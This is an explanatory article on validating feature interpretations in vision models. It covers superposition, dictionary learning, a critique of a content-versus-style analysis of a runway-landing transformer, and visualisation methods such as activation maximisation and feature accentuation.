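# Validating feature interpretations in vision models by visualisation and ablation

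## Features, components and heads in vision models

A vision model is a neural network that takes in an image and returns information about it, such as the name of an object, the distance to each surface, or the position of a runway's corners. To do this, the model computes very many intermediate values, called its internal activity. The weights that produce these values come from training, so no engineer gave the values a meaning. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what they stand for. It usually studies features, which are patterns in the internal activity that researchers claim stand for properties of the image, such as "runway edge" or "satellite colour palette". Validating an interpretation means checking such a claim against the model itself.

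### One image through a vision transformer

Most recent work of this kind studies vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) fed the transformer, a network designed for text, pieces of images in place of words.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) adapted the small vision transformer DINOv2-S to find runways. The model divides a 224 × 224 pixel colour photograph into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels square. A linear map turns each patch's 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values into a vector of 384 numbers, called the patch token. The model then adds a vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. It also uses a class token, which belongs to no patch, starts out the same for every image and gathers information about the whole image.

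The tokens pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. Each layer begins with several attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes weights over all the tokens that sum to one. It applies a linear map to the tokens' vectors, takes their weighted average, and adds the result to the token's own vector. An MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network, then processes each token separately. The "neurons" of a transformer are usually the hidden units of this MLP, though some writers use the word for any single coordinate of an activation vector.

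In a vision transformer, only attention carries information from one patch to another. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, measured how much this exchange improves classification on a 100-class version of ImageNet. A small vision transformer classified 69.2% of images correctly without its attention blocks, compared with 78.2% with them. Much of its recognition therefore depends on what each patch contains on its own.

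Attention heads and MLPs both add to the token, which makes the token a running sum (the literature calls it the residual stream). In the notation of *From Concepts to Components* (2025), the sum at layer l is

r_l = r_{l−1} + a_{l,1} + a_{l,2} + … + a_{l,H} + m_l

where a_{l,h} is the contribution of attention head h and m_l that of the MLP. This is why it makes sense to talk of removing one attention head: it supplies one term of a sum. The terms are not independent, however. Each layer computes its contributions from the sum so far, so a change in layer 2 alters what layers 3 to 12 add.

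After the last layer, a task head turns the tokens into an output. For classification, the head can be a single linear layer on the class token, with one score per class. For a depth map, a linear layer can act on each patch token separately. Such small heads can still do well. *DINOv3* (2025), the report on a much larger vision transformer, describes a linear head trained on top of the frozen model. It marked out the objects in a standard set of scenes with an overlap score of 55.9, when the best system of any kind scored 63.0. For such a simple head to come that close, most of the processing must already have been done in producing the tokens, so the tokens are the place to look for features.

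"Head" therefore has two meanings, and the common phrase "downstream head" can refer to either. A later attention head reads a feature from the tokens and writes something back into them, while a task head reads the tokens and produces the answer. If the task head is linear, its weights give the change in output when a feature grows by one unit. A feature's effect through an attention head cannot be read off in this way, because the weights the head places on the tokens change from image to image, and what it writes may never affect the answer. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) uses separate terms for the two. The model it studies, AION-1, has twelve attention heads in each of twelve layers, and a separately trained "readout" predicts a galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates its distance.

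Convolutional networks, an older design than vision transformers, use filters instead of tokens and attention heads. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps. In work on convolutional networks, "neuron" often means a filter together with its map. Units near the input respond to a few neighbouring pixels, and deeper units respond to wider areas. A filter responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. Vision transformers have much less of this structure built in. Any patch can use information from any other from the first layer, and the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

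### Neurons, directions and dictionaries

A single neuron is the obvious place to look for a feature, and some neurons respond to one clear subject. Many others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to things that seem unrelated. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a neuron in the sixteenth layer of a vision transformer that fires for circles, squares, and the colours pink and red. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the convolutional network InceptionV1, fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars.

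A neuron that responds to several features is weak evidence for superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Superposition is the usual explanation for such neurons, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating the features away from the neurons is enough to produce them. Suppose a model has two neurons and only two features, one along (0.8, 0.6) and the other along (−0.6, 0.8). The directions are perpendicular, so the model has room for both, yet each neuron responds to both features.

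Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of October 2026, goes further and denies that superposition was the cause in InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. On this view, the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University replies that the essay is little more than a hunch, and Cammarata too calls it a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide support from language models, where they found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases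 they sampled. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides evidence against it from AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The main directions of variation in AlexNet's activity gave fuller explanations than its most important neurons did, and people in a user study found them easier to understand. It would be rash to assume that the neuron is, or is not, the right unit for a new vision model.

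The main alternative is to treat a feature as a direction in the space of activations. A token z is then a weighted sum of directions,

z = x1·d1 + x2·d2 + x3·d3 + …

where each d is a vector of length one and each x is the strength of that feature in this token. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, give the linear representation hypothesis an exact form with three conditions: there are many more directions than dimensions, any two directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few of the strengths differ from zero for any one token.

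Two dimensions are too few for the directions to be nearly perpendicular, but they are enough to see the arithmetic. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) fits three colours into two neurons by spacing them 120 degrees apart. Here are the same three directions with other labels:

- runway edge: d1 = (1, 0)
- satellite palette: d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
- haze: d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

A patch with edge at strength 2, palette at strength 1 and no haze gives

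z = 2·(1, 0) + 1·(−0.5, 0.87) = (1.5, 0.87).

The two neurons' activations are 1.5 and 0.87, but neither is the strength of a feature. Projecting z onto the palette direction doesn't recover the palette's strength either. The result is 1.5 × (−0.5) + 0.87 × 0.87, or about zero, as if the palette were absent, because the edge's contribution cancels the palette's. Knowing all three directions is still not enough to recover the strengths, because the directions sum to zero, so strengths of 3, 2 and 1 produce the same z as strengths of 2, 1 and 0. A preference for few terms singles out the correct answer, since only one combination of two features fits if strengths can't be negative. Anthropic's interpretability researchers make the general point in their online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that sparsity makes it possible to tell which features produced an activation.

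The directions in a real model are not known beforehand, so dictionary learning estimates both the directions and their strengths from a large collection of activations. Each direction it finds is called an atom. K-SVD, an older algorithm, alternates between choosing a few strengths for each activation with the atoms fixed and adjusting the atoms to fit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a small network instead. Its first layer computes a strength for every atom, a sparsity rule sets nearly all of these to zero, and its second layer adds up the remaining atoms to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Fel and colleagues trained an SAE with 32,000 atoms on the 768-number tokens of DINOv2-B, allowing about eight atoms per token, and it reproduced over 88% of the variation. They had adopted the linear hypothesis as a working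 baseline, but they found that the atoms were less perpendicular and the activity less sparse than it predicts. They suggest that a token may be better described as a blend of a few typical examples, such as a rabbit among animals and brown among colours.

### Content and style

Two images can show the same runway from the same point on the approach, with the runway corners on the same pixels, and still look different. One from a flight simulator has flat grey tarmac and clean edges, while one from satellite photographs has grain, a yellowish cast and some haze. The layout of edges, markings and horizon that the images share is their content, and the differences in their appearance are style.

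Whether something counts as style or content depends on the task. Valentin and colleagues define style as anything incidental to locating the runway, even if it helped the model during training. Haze is therefore style in their case, but it would be content for a model that estimates visibility.

Components other than atoms could also carry content or style. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied whole attention heads in CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They searched automatically for the phrases that best accounted for each head's output. The phrases for one head included "a semicircular arch" and "an isosceles triangle", those for another listed colours, and those for a third described woven and quilted textures. These phrases show only what varies in a head's output, so they don't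 establish that the shapes are content and the colours and textures are style. A classifier of fabrics, for example, would need the textures.

### What a validation has to show

Researchers check such labels mainly by visualisation, probing and ablation. Visualisation means looking at the images or patches that activate a component most, or synthesising an image that activates it as strongly as possible. A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a property, such as an object's size, from the internal activations of a vision model whose weights stay fixed.

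Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures the effect on the output, which can depend on what replaces the contribution. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, which for an attention head deletes one term from the running sum. Mean ablation uses the component's average over many images. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated everything that the MLPs of a large CLIP model add directly to its final representation, ImageNet accuracy fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Resample ablation uses the component's value on another image. When Zhang and colleagues did this to the whole first layer of AION-1, using an image of another galaxy, the redshift predictions became worthless.

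Suppose someone looks at the patches that activate an atom in a landing model and writes, "this is a content feature the model uses." This description combines three claims. The first is that the atom responds to runway edges, as its label implies, rather than to something that tends to accompany them, such as any border between dark and light. The second is that the model's output depends on the atom. The third is that the atom is a distinct part of the model, which one could remove or edit without changing the other features.

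A correct label for a feature does not show that the model uses it. Suppose the two-neuron model above has a linear task head that multiplies the neurons by 1 and 0.58 and adds the results. One unit of runway edge raises the output by 1, and one unit of haze lowers it by 1. One unit of satellite palette contributes −0.5 through one neuron and +0.5 through the other, so the output does not change. The palette feature could therefore have flawless top-activating examples and still have no effect on the answer.

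Showing that a model uses a neuron doesn't establish what the neuron detects, either. For the patch with edge 2 and palette 1, this task head returns 2, the correct strength of the edge. Setting the second neuron to zero changes the output to 1.5. The second neuron does not respond to runway edges; it was correcting for the palette's effect on the first neuron. But an experimenter who saw the output change might well conclude that it detects them. Zhang and colleagues met a harder case in AION-1. Most of the benefit the model gets from galaxy images depends on one attention head, and none of the astronomical calculations they tried explains what that head computes.

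The claim that a property has its own component needs separate evidence, because a model can use a property that is spread across several components. One attention head in AION-1 gave by far the best linear readings of how spread out a galaxy is, but when Zhang and colleagues ablated it, the redshift predictions hardly changed. The predictions became much worse when they replaced the galaxy images with compact blobs of the same brightness, which indicates that the model does use a galaxy's extent. The information was spread over several attention heads, so enough remained after one was removed. Finding separate features with an SAE is not sufficient evidence either, because an SAE is designed to produce them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that dictionary learning can return interpretable features even from a model without superposition.

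## A worked case: content and style in a runway-landing model

In May 2026, Valentin and colleagues used pictures and head weights to argue that an aviation authority could one day approve a model like their runway finder. They think that, to be approved, a model must at least separate content from style in its internal activity, and its output must depend mostly on content. Their argument includes no ablation, so it is a good case for seeing how much pictures and head weights can show on their own.

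### Why a regulator comes into it

Airliner designers aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They can specify each step of ordinary software in advance, but a neural network learns its behaviour from data, so they have to rely on test results. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, tests alone do not count as proof that errors are absent. High accuracy on test images doesn't show whether a model finds runway edges or relies on some quirk of the image source.

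Valentin and colleagues draw on guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. In its concept paper of March 2024, EASA asks developers to monitor a system's inputs and outputs and to design the system "with the ability to build its own individual situation representation". Valentin and colleagues treat the patch tokens as this representation and try to show what the tokens contain.

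The fit is rather loose. EASA defines a situation representation as information about the environment, the system and the human user, processed so that the system can extrapolate into the near future. The objective applies to systems that collaborate with a pilot. EASA's example of a visual landing system belongs to a lower level because it only gives the pilot extra information. EASA would raise the level if the system were linked to an autopilot. Another objective in the same document is closer to what Valentin and colleagues did. Under it, developers should document how they explain a model, and for convolutional networks EASA lists "maximally activating inputs" among the possible methods. EASA also states that the document is not definitive guidance, and in June 2026 it released a proposed third issue for comment (EASA, 2026).

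### From an image to four corners

The model receives a crop that contains the target runway and returns the positions of the runway's four corners, called keypoints. A separate calculation combines these with the known shape of the runway to estimate the aircraft's position. The camera is often several kilometres away, so the runway may be less than ten pixels wide. An error of more than two pixels can then shift the estimate by hundreds of metres, mostly along the line of approach.

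The task head takes the 256 patch tokens from DINOv2-S. For each corner k it has one learned vector w_k of 384 numbers, the length of a token. It multiplies this vector with every patch token z_p to get a score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the 256 logits into weights that sum to one. The predicted corner is the weighted average of the patch centres c_p:

logit_pk = w_k·z_p

α_pk = exp(logit_pk) / Σ_q exp(logit_qk)

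corner_k = Σ_p α_pk c_p

The head has 4 × 384 = 1,536 weights. Valentin and colleagues kept it this small so that nearly all the work of finding the runway would have to be done in computing the tokens.

Patch centres are 14 pixels apart, so the model predicts positions between them by dividing the weight between neighbouring patches. Suppose all the weight for one corner falls on two patches centred at pixel columns 105 and 119. If their logits are equal, the prediction is column 112. If the left logit falls by one unit, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73 and the prediction moves 3.2 pixels, to column 115.2. A fairly small change in one logit can therefore cause a serious error for a landing system.

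The images come from a public dataset of runway approaches, described in *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026). The dataset contains the same aircraft positions rendered from five image sources. Valentin and colleagues used four of them: the flight simulator X-Plane, Google Earth Studio, and satellite images from ArcGIS and Bing Maps. About 64% of the data comes from airports with parallel runways, where the image alone does not determine which runway the pilot wants. Valentin and colleagues therefore painted a small coloured square in the top left patch to mark the left, right or centre runway, and excluded that patch from the analysis of atoms.

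They trained two versions of the model, each with five random seeds. One started from DINOv2-S, which its developers had pretrained on a large general collection of images. The other had the same architecture but started from random weights and trained for twice as long.

### 512 atoms, eight at a time

Valentin and colleagues then used the dictionary-learning algorithm K-SVD to approximate each token as a combination of at most eight of 512 atoms. They fitted the dictionary to five tokens from each of 47,472 test images: the class token and the four patch tokens that the head weighted most heavily. Without this selection, background patches would have dominated the dictionary, because they are almost a hundred times as common as patches that matter for the task. On tokens held out from the selected pool, the atoms reproduced more than 90% of the variation.

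The choice of pool is reasonable, but the 90% measures the dictionary's fit only on that pool. Valentin and colleagues then used the dictionary to describe all 12.2 million patch tokens in the test images, and every later result depends on those descriptions. Only four patches in 256 (1.6%) had qualified for the pool, and the quality of the fit on the rest is unknown. Matching pursuit, the procedure that picks the atoms for a token, keeps picking up to its limit of eight even when none of them fits well. A patch of forest could therefore count as an activation of a tarmac atom because the dictionary has nothing better for forest. They list an analysis of the dictionary's coverage among the steps still needed for certification.

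The missing 10% could matter even for the selected patches. The head works on whole tokens, including whatever the atoms fail to reproduce, and the two-patch example shows how sensitive it is to small differences. An easy check is to run the head on the rebuilt tokens and measure how many pixels the corners move. Valentin and colleagues report the variance explained but not this pixel error.

### Sorting atoms by image source

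The next step is to decide which atoms are content. All four image sources show runway approaches, but they look different. An atom that is active about equally often in all four is therefore more likely to respond to something they share, such as runway markings. One that is active mainly in X-Plane is more likely to respond to the look of X-Plane. The activation rate of atom j in source s is

p_j^s = (patches in s where atom j has a strength other than zero) / (all patches in s)

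and the coefficient of variation measures how unequal the four rates are:

CV_j = (standard deviation of the four rates) / (mean of the four rates)

An atom with rates of 2.0%, 1.8%, 2.2% and 2.0% has a CV of 0.07. An atom with a rate of 4% in X-Plane and zero elsewhere has a CV of 1.73, the highest possible with four sources. Valentin and colleagues split the atoms at the median CV, calling the lower half content and the upper half style. Other researchers define content and style differently, but this definition has the advantage that it doesn't use the model's accuracy or the head's weights, so an atom can't be labelled content because it helped the prediction.

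However, a cut at the median puts half the atoms on each side whatever the model. A model whose atoms all depended on the image source would still be given 256 content atoms, and so would a model with no style atoms. The split therefore cannot be evidence that the model separates content from style, which was the first thing they wanted to establish. That evidence has to come from the pictures or the head.

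The four sources are also less varied than their number suggests, because three of them are based on satellite imagery. Bougacha and colleagues trained runway detectors on one source at a time and tested them on the others. The ArcGIS and Bing Maps detectors worked reasonably well on each other's images, while the X-Plane detector did well on X-Plane and badly everywhere else. This overlap affects the CV of atoms that distinguish simulated from satellite images. An atom active only in X-Plane has a CV of 1.73, while one active at 2% in each of the three satellite sources and never in X-Plane has a CV of 0.58. Both carry the same information about style, but the satellite atom scores a third as high and could easily fall in the content half.

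Anything that all four sources share will also look like content. Valentin and colleagues raise this problem, with clear skies as their example. It affects this dataset, which Bougacha and colleagues restricted to optimal weather because some of the sources cannot simulate bad weather or night. Valentin and colleagues list haze and time-of-day lighting as style properties, but the dataset does not vary them systematically.

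Content can also be misclassified as style. If threshold markings look different in X-Plane and in satellite photographs, the model may represent them with two atoms, one for each source. Both atoms would count as style, even though both help to locate the runway.

Equal rates do not guarantee that an atom responds to the same thing in each source. It could be active on 2% of patches in every source, but on tarmac in the satellite images and on lakes in X-Plane. The dataset allows a stricter test, because many images show the same runway from the same position in several sources. One could crop these images identically and check whether an atom is active on the same patches in each. Small misalignments between the sources would make the comparison less precise, but an atom would be much less likely to pass by accident.

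### Eight atoms in pictures

To check whether the labels made sense, Valentin and colleagues looked at the four patches that most strongly activate each of four content atoms and four style atoms, along with some of the surrounding image. The content atoms activate on threshold markings, tarmac edges and horizon lines, while the style atoms activate on rendering artefacts and the texture of the surroundings. They conclude that the pictures support the sorting by CV, and point out that a certification reviewer could inspect such pictures directly.

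They also describe the eight atoms as "slightly curated". This matters because there were 256 atoms to choose from in each half. If only one content atom in ten responded to runway structure, there would still be about 25 that did, enough to pick four for a convincing figure. The pictures show that some atoms fit their labels, but not how many do. A better test would be to draw 50 atoms at random from each half, hide the labels, and have people judge whether the patches show runway structure. That would give an error rate for the split.

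The pictures also show only part of an atom's activity. K-SVD allows negative strengths, where a token contains the reverse of an atom's direction. The activation rate counts both positive and negative strengths, but the pictures show only the patches with the largest positive ones. An atom could have positive strengths on runway edges and negative strengths on something quite different.

### What the reliance score measures

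The pictures leave open whether the head uses the atoms. For this, Valentin and colleagues calculate a reliance score for each atom:

score_j = ‖W·d_j‖ × E|x_j|

W contains the head's four vectors w_k, and d_j is the atom's direction. The first factor measures how much one unit of the atom changes the logits, taking the four corners together. The second factor is the atom's average absolute strength over all patches, including those where it is zero. An atom scores high if the head is sensitive to it and it is often or strongly active. The content share is the sum of the content atoms' scores divided by the total.

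| Version | Mean error, training images | Mean error, test images | Median error, test images | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 1.6 px | 4.39 px | 1.91 px | 81.7% |
| From scratch | 1.7 px | 7.45 px | 3.19 px | 79.8% |

A content share of about 80% does not by itself show that the head weights content atoms more heavily than style atoms, even though only half the atoms are content. The score multiplies the head's weights by the atoms' activity, and differences in activity alone could produce that figure. For example, if ‖W·d_j‖ is the same for every atom, and content atoms have a mean activity of 0.4 and style atoms 0.1, the content share is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%.

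The way Valentin and colleagues sorted the atoms makes such a gap likely. Suppose every atom is active on the same share of patches, and equally strongly, in the sources where it occurs. The content atoms occur in all four sources and the style atoms in only one. If the sources are equally large, the content atoms are four times as active over the whole dataset, which gives exactly the 80% of the indifferent head. Real style atoms are probably not all confined to a single source, so the true gap may be smaller, and part of the 81.7% would then reflect a real preference. Reporting the two factors separately would settle this. Another test is to replace W with random vectors and recalculate the share. If a random head also gets about 80%, the trained head's share is not evidence of a preference.

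The softmax creates a different problem, because it lets an atom get a high reliance score without affecting the output. Suppose an atom is active at strength 1 on every patch of every image and adds one unit to each logit. This multiplies every exponential in the softmax by the same factor, which cancels when the softmax divides by their sum, so the corners do not move. The atom still gets a high reliance score because it is always active. Its rate is also the same in all four sources, so its CV is zero and it counts as content.

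In the two-patch example, this constant atom scores 1, while an atom that adds one unit to only the left patch scores 0.5. Removing the constant atom changes nothing, but removing the other moves the corner by 3.2 pixels, which is more than the pretrained model's median error.

An atom does not have to be perfectly constant for this to matter. The head responds to differences between patches of the same image, while the score counts all of an atom's activity. When an atom's contribution is small, removing it moves corner k by approximately

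−(w_k·d_j) × Σ_p α_pk x_jp (c_p − corner_k)

where x_jp is the atom's strength on patch p. Activity on patches with almost no weight α drops out of this sum, and activity on one side of the predicted corner offsets activity on the other. For a constant atom the sum is zero. For the atom on the left patch it gives 3.5 pixels, close to the exact 3.2. A score built on this expression would be about as easy to compute as the original, and it would measure something much nearer to influence on the answer.

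Comparing the two versions of the model also tests the score, which performs poorly. Both versions fit the training images about equally closely, but the one trained from scratch is much worse on test images. By Valentin and colleagues' definition, style can help in training but does not carry over to new images, so one would expect the version that generalises worse to rely more on style. Its style share is 20.2%, against 18.3% for the pretrained version, but this difference is smaller than the variation between seeds, which is about five percentage points. They acknowledge that the score cannot explain the gap in accuracy.

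They nevertheless suggest that both versions do well because they focus on content. That is hard to assess without a model with a low content share. A keypoint model trained only on X-Plane might have one, given how badly the X-Plane detector of Bougacha and colleagues did on other sources. If its content share were also near 80%, the score would be of little use for telling good models from bad ones.

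### A detector for images outside the model's scope

Valentin and colleagues also use the atoms in a monitor that would run during flight and discard a prediction when the model detects too little content in the image. They call such an image "out of model scope".

The monitor averages the patch tokens, using the head's own weights α, and breaks the average down into at most eight atoms. It then calculates the probability that the image is in scope from the list of active atoms:

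probability = σ(b + Σ_j β_j a_j)

Here a_j is 1 if atom j is active and 0 if not, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Valentin and colleagues required b to be zero or negative and every β_j to be zero or positive. An image with no useful atoms therefore counts as out of scope, and each active atom can only raise the probability. A penalty on the sum of the β_j sets most of them to zero.

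They used the normal test crops as in-scope images. To make out-of-scope images, they cropped the same photographs so that all four runway corners lay outside the frame. At one setting of the penalty, the monitor kept 34 of the 512 atoms and reached an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it gives a random normal crop a higher probability than a random out-of-scope crop 96% of the time. Of the 34 atoms, 78% were content.

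Valentin and colleagues compare the 78% with the 50% expected from a random choice of atoms. That baseline is too low for much the same reason as before. If the sources are equally large, an atom that occurs in only one of them can help with at most a quarter of the images, but its weight is penalised at the same rate as any other atom's. The fitting procedure will therefore tend to choose atoms that occur in all the sources, even if some style atoms mark the runway perfectly in their own source.

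The AUROC is strong evidence that the atoms can be used to detect whether the runway corners are in view. Whether they can be used to detect that the model is about to make a mistake is a separate question. Other researchers already use the same term, "out-of-model-scope detection", for this second task. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* to mean discarding incorrect predictions. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply that meaning to runway detection in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, where an image is out of scope if the model cannot handle it, even if it closely resembles the training data.

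The landing model does make such mistakes. Its mean test error is more than twice its median error, which Valentin and colleagues attribute to a long tail of images in which the runway is heavily hidden or partly out of frame. These images would test the monitor harder than crops without any corners, particularly since the system already assumes that an earlier stage finds the runway and crops around it. Plotting the monitor's probability against the pixel error would show whether the monitor catches the mistakes. If it does, it would have an advantage over detectors that only flag an image as unusual, because it could also identify the missing atoms. A maintenance engineer could use that information, provided the atoms are labelled correctly.

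### The missing ablation

Valentin and colleagues leave the ablation of individual atoms to future work, although it would be unusually easy for this model. The atoms describe the tokens after the last layer, and only the small head follows. Removing atom j means subtracting (w_k·d_j) x_jp from each logit and recalculating the corners, without running the transformer again. Zero and mean ablation give the same result here, because using the atom's average strength instead of zero adds the same amount to every logit for a given corner, and the softmax cancels it. Resample ablation could give a different result.

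One could remove all the style atoms and measure the error in pixels, then do the same with the content atoms. Removing the more active half of the dictionary is likely to do more damage whatever the atoms stand for, so the experiment needs a control that removes random groups of atoms with the same total activity. The pixel errors would also show how much the style share of 18.3% matters for landing. In the two-patch example, a change of about 0.6 in the difference between the logits moves a corner by two pixels, so a share of that size could be harmless or could ruin the position estimate.

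Valentin and colleagues did not use the dataset's fifth image source, Microsoft's Flight Simulator, so it offers a further test. If the style atoms represent the look of the other four sources, removing them should not raise the model's error much on Flight Simulator images, and might even lower it. If the error rises sharply, either the labels are wrong or the model needs some of what Valentin and colleagues call style.

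Even a good result would apply only to the last step of the model. The satellite palette might affect an earlier layer and change how strongly the runway-edge atom responds. Removing the palette atom at the last step would leave that change in place, and the edge atom would still count as content.

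## The case for inspecting what activates a feature

As the two-neuron model illustrated, a component can affect the output without detecting what an experimenter would guess. Defenders of visual inspection therefore argue that researchers can't learn what a feature means from any measure of its importance, whether based on weights or ablation, and have to look at what activates it.

A linear probe also connects activity to a meaning, but only one that the experimenter has already thought of and labelled. Looking at the images that activate a feature can reveal a meaning nobody had in mind. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neurons in InceptionV1 that confused them at first. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth areas on the other, and the network seems to use them to find object boundaries, especially against an out-of-focus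 background. The researchers had not expected such a feature, so they would not have built a probe for it.

Olah and colleagues accept that this kind of work is qualitative, but note that the discovery of cells under the microscope was qualitative too. They also hold it to the scientific standard of falsifiability. The claim "this neuron detects curves" meets that standard because it predicts how the neuron will respond to untested images.

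### Looking at real images

The most common method is to run the model on a large collection of images, record a component's activation at every position, and display the few images or patches with the highest values. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in the early layers of a vision transformer can seem meaningless until the display also shows the single patch with the strongest activation. One such feature responds to L-shaped corners that fit the patch grid, but stays inactive when the same corner is split across several patches. This would be hard to guess from whole images.

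Top-activating examples can still suggest the wrong meaning. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studies neuron 3b:379 in InceptionV1. Many of the images that activate it most strongly show clocks, so a reader could easily mistake it for a clock detector. Strong activations are also rare, and the neuron might respond to something quite different when it fires weakly.

To check this, Cammarata and colleagues sampled images from the neuron's full range of activations. The strongest activations came from clear curves in one orientation, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative ones from curves facing another way. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 of the images by hand without seeing the activations. Most of the images that looked like curves activated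 the neuron weakly or not at all, because strong activations are rare.

The researchers therefore weighted each activation level by its size as well as its frequency. If a neuron fires at strength 1 on 90 patches and at strength 50 on two, those two patches supply 100 of its 190 units of activity. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the activity of 3b:379, which supports the label but leaves 45% to explain.

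Heatmaps help show what in an image caused a response. The simplest kind colours each position by the feature's activation there. This shows where the feature fires, but in a transformer the information may have come from another patch through attention. An attribution map instead estimates how much each part of the input contributed. For 3b:379, the previous layer's contributions can be calculated exactly, because the neuron's value before its nonlinearity is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Cammarata and colleagues visualised these contributions and traced the neuron's response to the curves in the images.

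The pictures also showed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had sorted as unrelated, and the researchers suggest that these were labelling errors. They may be right, but the method could draw a curve even where the neuron's inputs were responding to noise. It draws whatever those inputs respond to, and they are largely simpler curve and line detectors.

### Synthesising an image

Activation maximisation does without the image collection. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats this many times. For a feature with direction d, the objective is

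x* = argmax_x [ z(x)·d − λR(x) ]

where z(x) is the model's activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that this separates what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. If a neuron responds only to curves, the procedure has no reason to draw a clock's numerals.

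Without the penalty, or some other form of regularisation, the procedure tends to produce noise. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 10 for a clean runway edge, and the neuron also has a tiny sensitivity of 0.01 to each of the 50,000 pixels, positive for some and negative for others. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the activation adds 0.01 × 0.1 × 50,000 = 50, so faint static would raise it five times as much as the edge does. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert don't fully understand why such patterns form in real networks, but they attribute them partly to layers that skip or pool pixels.

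Each remedy has a drawback. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses noise but also real edges. Shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly before each step favours patterns that survive such changes, though this alone is often not enough. Restricting the search to the outputs of a network trained to generate realistic images gives good-looking results, but makes it unclear which details come from the model under study and which from the generator.

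A single synthetic image may also show only part of what activates a feature. For one neuron in InceptionV1, the basic method produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron mostly responds to fur. Real images that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. In the terms of the runway example, what looked like a content feature was closer to a style feature.

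### Deeper models and individual images

The usual remedies for noise work less well on vision transformers. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that pictures synthesised from one contained far more fine-grained variation than natural images do. Their method, MACO, relies on the fact that any image is a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over a set of natural images and optimises only the phases:

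x = F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})

Here r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ holds the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Fine-grained noise can't dominate the image, because the high-frequency waves never get stronger than they are in an average photograph. People also rely mainly on phase to recognise objects.

Fel and colleagues tested the pictures by synthesising images for 500 ImageNet classes and showing them to six other classifiers. For pictures made from a standard vision transformer, the classifiers named the intended class in 48–84% of cases, compared with 25–62% for the older method. People also predicted models' responses better with MACO's pictures. But realistic pictures are not necessarily faithful, and Fel and colleagues point out that showing a spurious feature may require an unnatural spectrum. MACO may therefore be unable to properly show an atom that responds to a style, such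 as the unusually smooth surfaces of a flight simulator, because it forces every picture to contain a photograph's usual amount of fine detail.

MACO still produces a general picture of a feature, which may not explain why the feature is active on one particular image. Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Accentuation*, address this by starting from the image in question, x₀, and maximising

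f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖

where f is the feature's activation and h is the model's activity in an early layer. The second term keeps the new image close to the original as the model processes it. Measuring closeness in pixels instead produced changes too subtle to be useful, while measuring it in a late layer let the procedure invent new objects. In one case the model had classified a barber shop as a truck. Accentuating "truck" showed that it had treated a wrinkled curtain as the truck's side.

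Hamblin and colleagues also checked whether the model processes accentuated images naturally. Its internal activity on ordinary synthetic images correlated poorly with its activity on real images of the same class. For accentuated images, the correlation was higher than between one real image and another. This result is reassuring about artefacts, but less reassuring about whether the method explains a single image, because the procedure may be moving that image towards a typical member of its class. The researchers acknowledge that it can use pathways found in other images.

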